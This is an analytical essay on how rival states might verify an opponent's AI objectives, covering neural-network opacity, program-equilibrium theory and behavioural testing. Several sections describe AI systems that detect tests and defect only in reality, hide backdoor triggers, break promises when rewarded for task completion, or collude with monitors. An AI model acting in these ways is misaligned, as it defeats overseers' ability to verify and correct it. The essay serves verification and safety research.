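# Verifying a rival's AI objectives when AI systems are opaque neural networks

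## What has to be verified, and why neural networks make it hard

Verification means checking a claim without relying on the word of whoever makes it. In arms control, inspectors count missiles and measure stocks of uranium. States that build powerful AI systems may want to check what each other's systems are trying to do, which is less tangible. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training, and nobody, including the people who built it, can tell what such a network will do by examining it.

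Suppose two rival states, A and B, each run an AI system that can find and exploit weaknesses in the other's power grid, banks and military networks. Both would prefer that neither system did so. A would hold its own system back if it could confirm that B's system won't exploit the restraint, and the same is true of B. Without that confirmation, A might hold back while B's system does not, which would leave A worse off than if it had never tried. Realist theories of international relations treat this kind of uncertainty about intentions as permanent. Here A is the inspector, which wants to check B's system, and B is the builder, which trained it. In a real agreement, each state would play both roles.

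### What A learns from the weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. The results depend on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples or tasks, scoring the results, adjusting the weights in whatever direction would have improved the score, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The builder designs the network and chooses the data and the scoring, but does not pick the weights or write the behaviour that results. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the resulting network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

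Suppose B hands over every weight. The weights determine what the network computes, and A can run it on any situation it can write down. But A has no way to work out from the weights how the network would behave in all the situations it hasn't tried. In ordinary software, a programmer might find the line of code that makes the program attack when A is vulnerable. In a neural network, that behavior would depend on many weights acting together, and the same weights would also affect many other behaviors. A can't test every input either. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, different inputs of just 100 fragments, and real inputs are often far longer.

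States already face a mild version of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran a suite of benchmarks on it in April 2026 and concluded that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. That is useful, but it only measures what the model can do, as observed from the outside. Language models can now make guesses about very small networks from their raw weights, though *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) documents guesses that reflect a familiar template more than the network itself.

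### A behaviour, a policy and an objective

"B's system won't exploit our restraint" could be a claim about a single behaviour, such as refusing a direct order to attack A's grid. A can test that by giving the order. It could also be about the system's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation it could meet, including those no tester has thought of. Or it could be about the system's objective, meaning what its behaviour aims at. Nobody can list a whole policy, which is why an inspector would want to know the objective. If A knew that B's system aimed only to defend B's networks, A could work out roughly what it would do in cases A never tested.

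Very different objectives can produce identical behaviour in every situation anyone has observed. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the trained agent played well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" require the same moves on the training levels, so watching the agent play those levels could not have shown which objective it had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result, and also found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went for the coin wherever it was.

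A version of o3, an OpenAI language model, taken from a training run without safety training, showed something closer to A's problem. A model can learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two look the same while the grader rewards what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by training copies of the model further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's a grader that rewards honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. In a version from earlier in the same training run, the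 gap was much smaller, 40% against 24%.

An inspector who saw only the 9% copy would have reported that the system keeps its promises, when its promise-keeping depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The result also counts against assuming that a system has one objective in all situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, so a model may seek the grader's approval when writing code and do something else in conversation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly allows that a system might score well in training because it aims at reward, because it aims at long-term power and good scores get it deployed, or because it has learned a mix of narrower aims that happen to earn good scores. All three lead to the same conduct in training but can lead to very different conduct afterwards. In the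 third case, there may be no single objective for A to find.

Inverse reinforcement learning faces a mathematical version of this difficulty. It tries to infer the reward function an agent maximises, a rule that scores the agent's actions in each state of its environment, from the agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit a given policy in a fixed environment. For example, one that gives every action the same score fits any policy, since every action is then optimal. Much of the more troublesome ambiguity goes away if the observer can choose new environments, as the researchers did when they moved the coin. A may well be able to do this. But the argument assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*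 (2017) drops that assumption and shows that an observer cannot infer the reward function from behaviour without assuming something about how the agent plans. The paper is about human preferences, but the same problem applies to AI systems. A system that leaves A's grid alone might have a harmless objective, or a hostile one that it pursues badly.

### Four claims

Whichever property A settles on, it has to confirm four claims about B:

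1. The inspected model has the stated property.
2. The inspected model is the one B uses.
3. B will go on using it unchanged.
4. B has no other system with comparable power.

If any one of them is false, A's assurance is worth very little, however solid the other three are.

**The model has the property.** *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's coding model Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. A tester who never mentioned a customer would have missed this. The figures don't show that anyone at Alibaba intended the difference, but the contractor gets worse code either way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found more generally that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models "can differ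 in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If A's inspectors miss a condition like this, B can prove that it runs the model they inspected and still be running a dangerous one.

**The inspected model is the model in use.** In April 2025 LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, said Meta had given it a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to suit human preferences and should have made this clearer (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). B could likewise show A a docile model and run another. It would need to make the swap only for the few requests that concern A. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with commercial providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper substitute, which can't be detected from any single response. The main technical answer is attestation, in which trusted hardware signs a statement of what it is running.

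**It will stay unchanged.** An inspection covers only the system as it was that day. B could retrain it the day after the inspectors leave, and the o3 experiment shows how much some extra documents can change a model's behavior. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that many served something other than the advertised model. These services also switch models over time, so the paper recommends repeating quick checks daily or every few thousand requests. B could also change the system's behavior without changing the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different routing rule for some users can materially change what a deployed system does.

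**A has to verify that B has no undeclared system.** Even if B's declared system is harmless, authentic and frozen, B could have a second one in a data centre that A doesn't know about. A's inspectors would then have certified the wrong system, and they couldn't discover this by examining the declared model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task along similar lines. In their scheme an inspector checks that declared uses of computing power are accurate and that the declared models have the required properties, then that known data centres are doing nothing undeclared and that no hidden ones exist. They add that the whole is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat goes where detection is least likely. Say A would catch a violation of the four claims above with probabilities of 95%, 90%,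 90% and 20%. B's risk of getting caught is then about 20%, and raising the 95% to 99% changes nothing. (Baker and colleagues allow that several small violations could add up to a large one, which this arithmetic ignores.)

Much of this work assumes that somebody else will supply the test for whether a model has the stated property. Baker and colleagues focus on ensuring that inspectors examine the right model, and leave open which technical rules would improve safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate goal. It uses limits on training compute as a proxy for danger, because the field's understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped for anything better. Inspectors can look for chips and data centres because these are physical objects. The opacity of neural networks causes the most difficulty in verifying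 the claim that the model has the stated property.

### When the builder is an adversary

AI companies already let outsiders test their models, and what those testers can do depends heavily on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester can only query the model and look at its outputs, from white-box access, where the tester can also examine its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input) and train it further. Grey-box access lies in between. Outside testers often get only black-box access, and only for a short time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anything deeper than black-box access requires the cooperation of whoever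 holds the model (*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, 2026), so A would need B's cooperation to get it.

B may want A to find nothing, whereas a company that invites testers in usually wants to hear about the problems they find. B knows that an inspection is coming and can train its system with the inspection in mind. It also decides which model, documents and staff A gets to see. If B runs the servers, it might recognise A's queries from their wording or network address and answer them differently. Baker and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think recognising tests may be difficult. B could also gain a lot from deceiving A, because A would then take fewer precautions against it.

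*Frontier AI Auditing* shows that existing practice is far from coping with this. It sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors test for a few weeks and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend months and gather their own evidence, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At the third, years of white-box access would catch most concealment, but a very sceptical party would still not rely on the result when the stakes are very high. Only the fourth, which the proposal calls "treaty-grade" and connects with US–China cooperation, is meant to deal with a well-funded cheat. According to the proposal, this level was infeasible as of January 2026.

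Even an honest B can't just tell A what its AI's objectives are. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, notes that why models behave in certain ways "is often difficult to predict, even for developers". B's officials might sincerely vouch for a system that would attack A in some situation they never considered. A couldn't discover this by interviewing them, bugging their offices or reading their cables, the traditional ways for states to find out what a rival intends.

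### How readable AI became opaque AI

Early writers on AI safety mostly pictured machines unlike opaque neural networks. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from around 2020, Anni Leskelä reconstructs their assumptions. They expected advanced AI to come from a deep theory of intelligence, so its design could be elegant and perhaps fully transparent to any mind of similar ability. Two such systems could check each other's source code or let a trusted third party check it. If their goals were compact utility functions, the systems could even merge those functions and act as allies. Work on program equilibrium, a stable outcome between programs that can read each other's code, also assumes this transparency.

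Leskelä attributes recent AI progress mainly to reinforcement learning in ever larger and more complex environments, and much less to understanding the building blocks of thought. If that continues, she argues, even superhuman systems could be as messy and opaque as brains, and might understand each other no better than people do. They might do worse, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living together, while two separately trained systems may have no such common background.

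Making the inspector more intelligent may not be enough to fix this. Leskelä notes that no human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action, let alone its motivations an hour later. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and is still not well understood despite years of work on its wiring. But the nematode is an imperfect comparison, because its wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each connection acts, so nobody can simulate the worm from it. If A has the weights, it can run B's network as often as it likes. This is an advantage over neuroscience, but A still has to deal with the 10^500 inputs.

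Leskelä thinks the older picture may still hold. Advanced systems might understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves in a more compact and readable form, and the gains from being trusted would give them a reason to. Commitments between AI systems would then be hard to verify at first and easier later. She is more doubtful about modular designs, in which an inspector could examine each part separately, because a capable system could use trustworthy-looking modules for underhanded purposes. She adds that redesign would not rule out secret changes a system had made to the world around it before making itself readable. In the case of A and B, such a change might be a copy of the old system left running on a server that A does not know about.

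## Programs that read each other before acting

A and B are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate by holding its system back or to defect by using it. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A does better by defecting whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone.

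Suppose each state submits a computer program instead of choosing a move itself. Each program reads the text of the other and then picks a move. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), calls two programs a program equilibrium if neither player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own program. This setup can make cooperation possible because a state that switches to a defecting program also changes what the other program reads, and the other program can respond.

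There are several ways to write such programs. They differ greatly in how much information one program needs about the other, and that largely determines which of them could work for trained networks.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that R. Preston McAfee had already described the same trick in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. The program doesn't need to understand its opponent, because it only checks whether the two files are identical.

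The same device works in any game. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs equilibria can produce. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that give every player at least its minimax value and that the players could reach by each following some strategy, possibly a random one. In the proof, all the players submit the same text, which lists the strategy each player should follow and the punishment the others will inflict on any player whose program differs from the text.

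In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is defection and the minimax value is 1, so some very lopsided deals can be equilibria. For example, if A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time, A gets 1.5 on average and B gets 4. This is a program equilibrium because A would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. Two programs that always defect are also still an equilibrium. Reading each other's programs therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, and A and B would still have to agree on which equilibrium to aim for.

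The scheme is also fragile. If B's programmers rename a variable or add a blank line, the two programs no longer match and both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of each one in advance.

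An identity test is easy to run on trained networks, because comparing two files of weights doesn't require understanding what the weights do. But A and B would pass only if they ran the same network, and rivals that train their systems separately will end up with different weights, even if the systems behave alike. If A and B did run the same network, each would know only that the other had the same system, not whether that system would leave its power grid alone.

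### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will too.

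Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is not obvious, because A's program needs a proof about B's program, whose move depends on finding a proof about A's program, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, posed a version of this problem to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

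Let X be the statement "A's program cooperates" and Y the statement "B's program cooperates", and write □X for "there is a proof of X". The argument then goes as follows:

1. A's program cooperates if there is a proof that B's does, so □Y → X. Likewise, □X → Y. Both facts follow directly from the code, so they are provable.
2. If there are proofs of both X and Y, then both are true: (□X and □Y) → (X and Y).
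3. A proof of "X and Y" gives a proof of each: □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(X and Y) → (X and Y). In words, if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then they do.
5. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. If the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P. Here P is "X and Y", so there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
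6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

By Löb's theorem, a proof of "if P is provable, then P is true" (written □P → P) is enough to prove P. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose S has a proof. Then there is a proof that "if S has a proof, then P". There is also a proof that S has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that arithmetic can carry out. Together these give a proof of P, and since □P → P, P is true. So if S has a proof, then P is true. That is what S states, so this reasoning proves S. S therefore has a proof, and P follows.

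The theorem can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues study a program with a more trusting default, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When two of these programs meet, each proves by the same argument that the other will defect, so both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when the trusting program meets a FairBot: FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates, so FairBot gets 5 and the trusting program gets 0. A state that designed its system to cooperate by default could therefore do worse once rivals could read it.

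A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues limit the search to proofs of at most k characters. They show that two such programs still cooperate when k is large enough. Checking all strings in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof, but the argument doesn't depend on the search order. Programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

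FairBot is far more robust than CliqueBot, because two FairBots can cooperate even if they were written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get a payoff of 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore has to establish more about its opponent than FairBot does, including how the opponent would treat a third party.

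All of this relies on step 1, which is difficult with neural networks. An opponent has to cooperate in a way that the other program can verify, and Critch and colleagues note that programs made of "spaghetti code" would go unrewarded even if they were meant to cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

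If A has the weights, it can run B's network on one input, and the record of that run proves what the network does on that input. But step 1 is the conditional claim that B's system will cooperate whenever there is a proof that A's system does. FairBot has a line of code that does this, but a network has no such line, and the claim would have to hold for every form in which the network might receive A's program and the proof. The promise not to exploit A's restraint is equally general. Checking it input by input would mean covering all 10^500 possible inputs, and nobody knows of a shortcut that works for large networks. The claim that the network always keeps the promise may also be false, because a network that almost always keeps it might still break it on some strange input.

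More powerful theorem provers would help with only part of this. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months, so producing long formal proofs is no longer a great obstacle. But the programs Duclaux and colleagues studied were a small library of bots with readable code, and they list the gap between these "toy programs" and large neural networks among the unsolved problems.

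### Running the other program

A can also find out what B's program does by running it. But if each program always runs the other before moving, neither will ever stop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without running the other. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting move.

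If both states submit this program, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on. At each level, the program has a probability ε of cooperating without running the other, which ends the chain. Every program earlier in the chain then copies that move, so both states cooperate with certainty. A chain takes 1/ε runs on average, which is 3 if ε is 1/3 and 100 if ε is 1%. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

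A larger ε makes the chain shorter, but it also gives a cheat more free cooperation. Say A submits this program and B submits one that always defects. A's program cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise it runs B's program, which defects, and copies the defection. B's expected payoff is

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

B would have got 3 by cooperating. It therefore gains from always defecting unless ε is at most 1/2.

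B can do better than that by randomising. Let B's program cooperate with probability q, drawn afresh in every run. A's program now cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q. Since the simulated run and the real one are separate draws, B's program will sometimes cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality, which earns it 5. B's expected payoff is

3qp + 5(1 − q)p + 1(1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

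B's payoff is 3 when B always cooperates (q = 1). The slope at that point is 1 − 3ε. If ε is above 1/3, the slope is negative, and B gains by cooperating slightly less often. If ε is at most 1/3, B's payoff rises all the way to q = 1, so B can't do better than by always cooperating. With ε = 0.4, for example, a program that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates five times out of six gets about 3.02.

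So the limit for these payoffs is 1/3. It applies to every program B could submit, provided the program eventually stops and each run draws its own random numbers. However complicated B's program is, it receives the same input in the simulation as in reality, so it has the same q in both. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a looser limit of 2/3 for a game in which the lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. In that game, defecting gains exactly one point whatever the opponent does, and randomising brings no further advantage.

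No one has to interpret B's program in this scheme, and A doesn't need to know why it cooperates or what its objective is. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues recommend simulation when the other program is hard to interpret. A can run B's network if B hands over the weights, which makes this by far the most promising scheme for neural networks.

But the scheme needs a true copy of B's network. If B supplies a docile substitute, A's program will imitate the moves of a system that B isn't using. Attestation is meant to prevent this. A runnable copy also reveals everything else the network can do, so B would prefer to prove one property and keep the rest secret.

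The copy must also be unable to tell simulation from reality. If B's program could tell, it could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. A's program would then cooperate every time and B would get 5 every time, whatever the value of ε. In the theory this can't happen, because the two inputs are identical. But a real AI system's input includes everything it can observe, such as the date, network traffic and whether a power station responds as a real one would. Language models can sometimes recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and the scheme fails to the extent that B's system can do this.

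Even a perfect simulation shows only what B's system does in the situation A simulates. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one decision with two possible moves, but B's system would have chances to exploit A's restraint over months or years, at moments that A doesn't choose and may not notice. A would have to simulate all of those situations, or enough of them that the rest didn't matter, which brings A back towards the problem of testing a whole policy.

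Simulation would be harder with more than two states. With three, each program has two opponents to simulate, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. That is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting the programs share a sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Each program passes a shortened version of the sequence to the copies it runs. These programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without a shared sequence, simulation-based programs can't reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. An agreement among several states would therefore need a source of randomness that all of them trusted, as well as true copies of each other's programs.

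A and B wouldn't have to agree on a scheme beforehand. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, although CliqueBot cooperates with neither. If A's program worked by proof and B's by simulation, A's program would have to be able to read B's, but B's would only have to be able to run A's.

### Acting on less than the whole program

Even if A's system has B's weights, it might be unable to use them. A network that reads another network must accept an input at least as large as the network it reads. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues observe in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) that modern networks are usually far larger than their inputs. They knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks that read each other in full, so they asked how much cooperation would still be possible if each program received only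 a single number measuring how different the two programs are.

In the paper's main example, each program consists only of a threshold, and it cooperates if its score is at or below that threshold. The score is the difference between the two players' thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each player. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the score never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate. If B lowers its threshold to 0.9, the difference becomes 0.1, so B's program defects 20% of the time and A's defects 10%. In the version of the game where a lone defector gets 4, this change reduces B's payoff from 3 to 2.9, so B has no reason to lower its threshold.

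The result depends on the payoffs. With the 5 points used above, B could lower its threshold to 0.75 and raise its payoff to 3.125. To make cooperation stable, the score would have to weigh the difference between the programs at least twice as heavily. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that for every outcome in which each player gets at least its minimax value, some score makes that outcome an equilibrium. A score that takes only the values 0 and 1 is enough.

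This moves the difficulty to producing the score. The paper suggests a trusted mediator, or two agents that can see they come from the same code base. For A and B, the mediator would have to measure how similarly two opaque networks decide when the stakes are high, which is more or less the original problem. The programs may also fail to learn to cooperate. When Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues started from random programs and let each learn to respond to the other, the programs generally ended up defecting. They partially cooperated only after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves.

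Language models already react to similarity scores, though not always sensibly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also responded to scores that were pure noise. B could exploit a system that cooperates because of a meaningless number just by influencing that number.

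**Beliefs about the other program.** Duclaux and colleagues study a more general kind of partial information. Each program receives a probability for every program that the opponent might have submitted. It cooperates if the total probability of programs that deserve cooperation meets a threshold set by its caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 requires at least 80%. It can still be cheated, because the actual opponent may be among the other 20%.

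Duclaux and colleagues' central theorem gives a condition under which such information is useless. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always make its program act differently without changing anything the opponent observes. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses its program at random, the only possible outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both players defect.

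The amount of information A has matters less than whether B could change what its system does without changing A's evidence. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, where A sees only how B's system behaves on certain test inputs. B can then change the system's behaviour on all other inputs without detection. Testing can deter this only if the system can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs.

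They also ran experiments with a library of eight programs, including FairBot, programs that always cooperate or always defect, and several that try to take advantage of others. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

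Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and information about how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. With information about the programs' text, the threshold was even lower, at 0.07. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an open problem in proof length. On the opposite assumption, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but the transition is less tidy.

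This is only mildly encouraging for A and B. It suggests that rivals who accept some risk could cooperate with much less than full access, but each program in the experiment had a list of its eight possible opponents and how they all behaved. A has no such list for B's network, and a transparency of 0.48 has no clear meaning when that network could be any that B might have trained. Duclaux and colleagues also treat cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so for them more transparency can be a danger.

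**Continuous parameters.** Training adjusts a network's weights gradually, while the theory of program equilibrium mostly deals with programs that someone writes all at once. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) tries to connect the two. In its simplest model, each player's program is a single number, and a higher number means more cooperation. A parameter γ sets how strongly each player's probability of cooperating also depends on the other's number. If γ is 0, neither player responds to the other, and if γ is 1, each responds to the other's number as strongly as to its own.

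Each player then learns selfishly, by repeatedly adjusting its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Both players start with a 50% chance of cooperating. From there, a player's payoff falls by 1.5 points per unit increase in its own probability of cooperating, and rises by 3.5 points per unit increase in its opponent's. When a player raises its own number, the opponent's probability of cooperating rises γ times as much as its own, so the adjustment raises the player's payoff if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, which means γ must be above 3/7, or about 0.43. Above this threshold, selfish learning initially moves both players towards cooperation, and below it towards defection.

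Todorov and colleagues found the same threshold when they added a small neural network to the model. But when the players also had to learn how strongly to respond, they reliably discovered cooperation only if that strength started well above the threshold, not if it started at zero. So two states couldn't count on ordinary training to produce systems that respond to each other in the right way, even with full access to each other's parameters.

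The model also assumes that everyone knows a higher number means more cooperation. Nobody could interpret a weight in a real neural network like B's so simply.

### When language models write the programs

An opaque AI system could also write a readable program and let that program act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models do this. They first checked whether models can read such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict from a strategy's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

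Copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten rounds, and from the second round on, the models could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive models regularly used feints, code that seems designed mainly to mislead the opponent, but they did not outperform their opponents by a substantial margin. In simulated evolution on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable.

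The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple strategies that respond to how the opponent has played, similar to tit for tat. A and B couldn't rely on this kind of learning if a single defection would be catastrophic, because they might not have a later round in which to respond.

Delegation gives A a program to read, but A would be checking that program and not the neural network that wrote it. This check would help only if B's neural network could act only through the program. That is easy to arrange in a game with two moves, but a system that defends a country's computer networks needs to do far more than a short program can. The more freedom B leaves to the neural network, the less A learns from the program.

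### What each scheme requires

| Scheme | What one side must have of the other's system | Can a trained network supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (Tennenholtz) | The complete file, for comparison | Yes, but both sides must run the same network |
| Proof (Barasz and colleagues; Critch and colleagues) | Code from which a proof of conditional cooperation follows | Not for large networks at present |
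| Simulation (Oesterheld; Cooper and colleagues) | A true, runnable copy that can't tell simulation from reality; with three or more players, shared randomness for the full range of outcomes | A runnable copy, yes; proof that it is the true one needs outside help, and its inability to recognise a simulation is doubtful |
| Similarity score (*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*) | One trustworthy number for how differently the two systems decide | Only if someone can measure this on the decisions that matter |
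| Beliefs (Duclaux and colleagues) | Evidence that would change if the system's behaviour changed | In part; test results alone leave other inputs unchecked |
| Continuous parameters (Todorov and colleagues) | All the parameters, and knowledge of how they affect cooperation | The parameters, yes; their effect on cooperation, mostly no |
| Delegation to a written program (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner) | The program's code, and assurance that the network acts only through it | Yes for simple games; doubtful for open-ended tasks |

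## Testing a rival's model by running it

The most direct way for A to check B's system is to put it in situations where it could exploit A's restraint and watch what the system does. A needs only black-box access and doesn't have to understand the network. But each test covers one situation, so what A can conclude depends on how closely the tests resemble the situations the system will face after the inspectors leave.

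### What a clean record proves

Suppose A tests B's system in one kind of situation, such as routine requests to scan a computer network, and the system would misbehave in a proportion p of these situations. If A picks n of them independently and at random, the system passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the system has a 37% chance of passing all 100 of 100 tests, so a clean result wouldn't rule out a 1% failure rate.

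For a bound with 95% confidence, A looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At a failure rate of 3/n, the model would have about a 5% chance of passing every test, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. So 10,000 clean tests put the failure rate below about 0.03%.

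Whether that bound is good enough depends on how often the system acts and how bad a failure would be. If it handles a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.03% still means 300 failures a day. A would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million. That may be practical when each test is a single question, but much less so when it is a simulated operation lasting several hours.

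The bound also applies only to the kind of situation A sampled. On other kinds, the failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

### Triggers the inspector never tries

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, or tokens, there are 100,000^8, or 10^40, possible triggers of eight tokens. If A had tried a billion triggers every second since the Big Bang, it would have tested fewer than one in 20 trillion of them.

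Suppose B's system attacks whenever it reads one particular string of eight tokens. On randomly chosen strings it attacks once in 10^40 attempts, so A's bound of 0.03% is correct for random inputs. The bound is useless in practice, because B knows the string and can send it whenever it likes. For some backdoors, there are proofs that no feasible number of queries would reveal them.

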